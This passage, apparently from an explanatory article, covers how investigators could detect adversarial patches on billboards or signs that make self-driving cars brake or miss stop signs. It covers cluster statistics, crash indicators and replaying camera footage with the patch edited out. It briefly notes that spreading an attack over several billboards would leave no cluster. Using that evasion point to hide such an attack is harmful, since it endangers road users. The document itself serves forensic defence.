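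Some attacks could show up as clusters. Suppose that 3,000 of a company's cars pass the billboard each month, and that its cars normally brake for no reason once in every 100,000 passes of a given place. The company would expect 0.03 such events at the billboard. If the attacker causes three in a month, the probability of at least that many by chance is roughly

0.03³ ÷ 6 ≈ 0.0000045, or about one in 220,000

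Even if the company watched 100,000 such places, chance alone would produce a cluster like this only about once every two months, so investigators could check each one. But the company would need reports of sudden braking as well as crashes, and an attacker who used three different billboards would leave no cluster.

A missed stop sign is harder to notice, because the car does not register the miss. At the October meetings, the European Commission presented research on indicators that could reveal danger before a crash. Distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with an AUC of 0.883. But that distance would look normal if a car ran a stop sign on an empty road. The company could catch that mistake by comparing the car's record with a map or with what its other cars detected at the same junction.

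The best evidence would be a short camera recording from just before the event. Investigators could run it through the same version of the model, which the records required by Regulation 156 should help them identify. If the model repeats its mistake, they could edit out the yellow square and run the recording again. A correct answer the second time would show that the square caused the error, but not who put it there or whether anyone intended the error.
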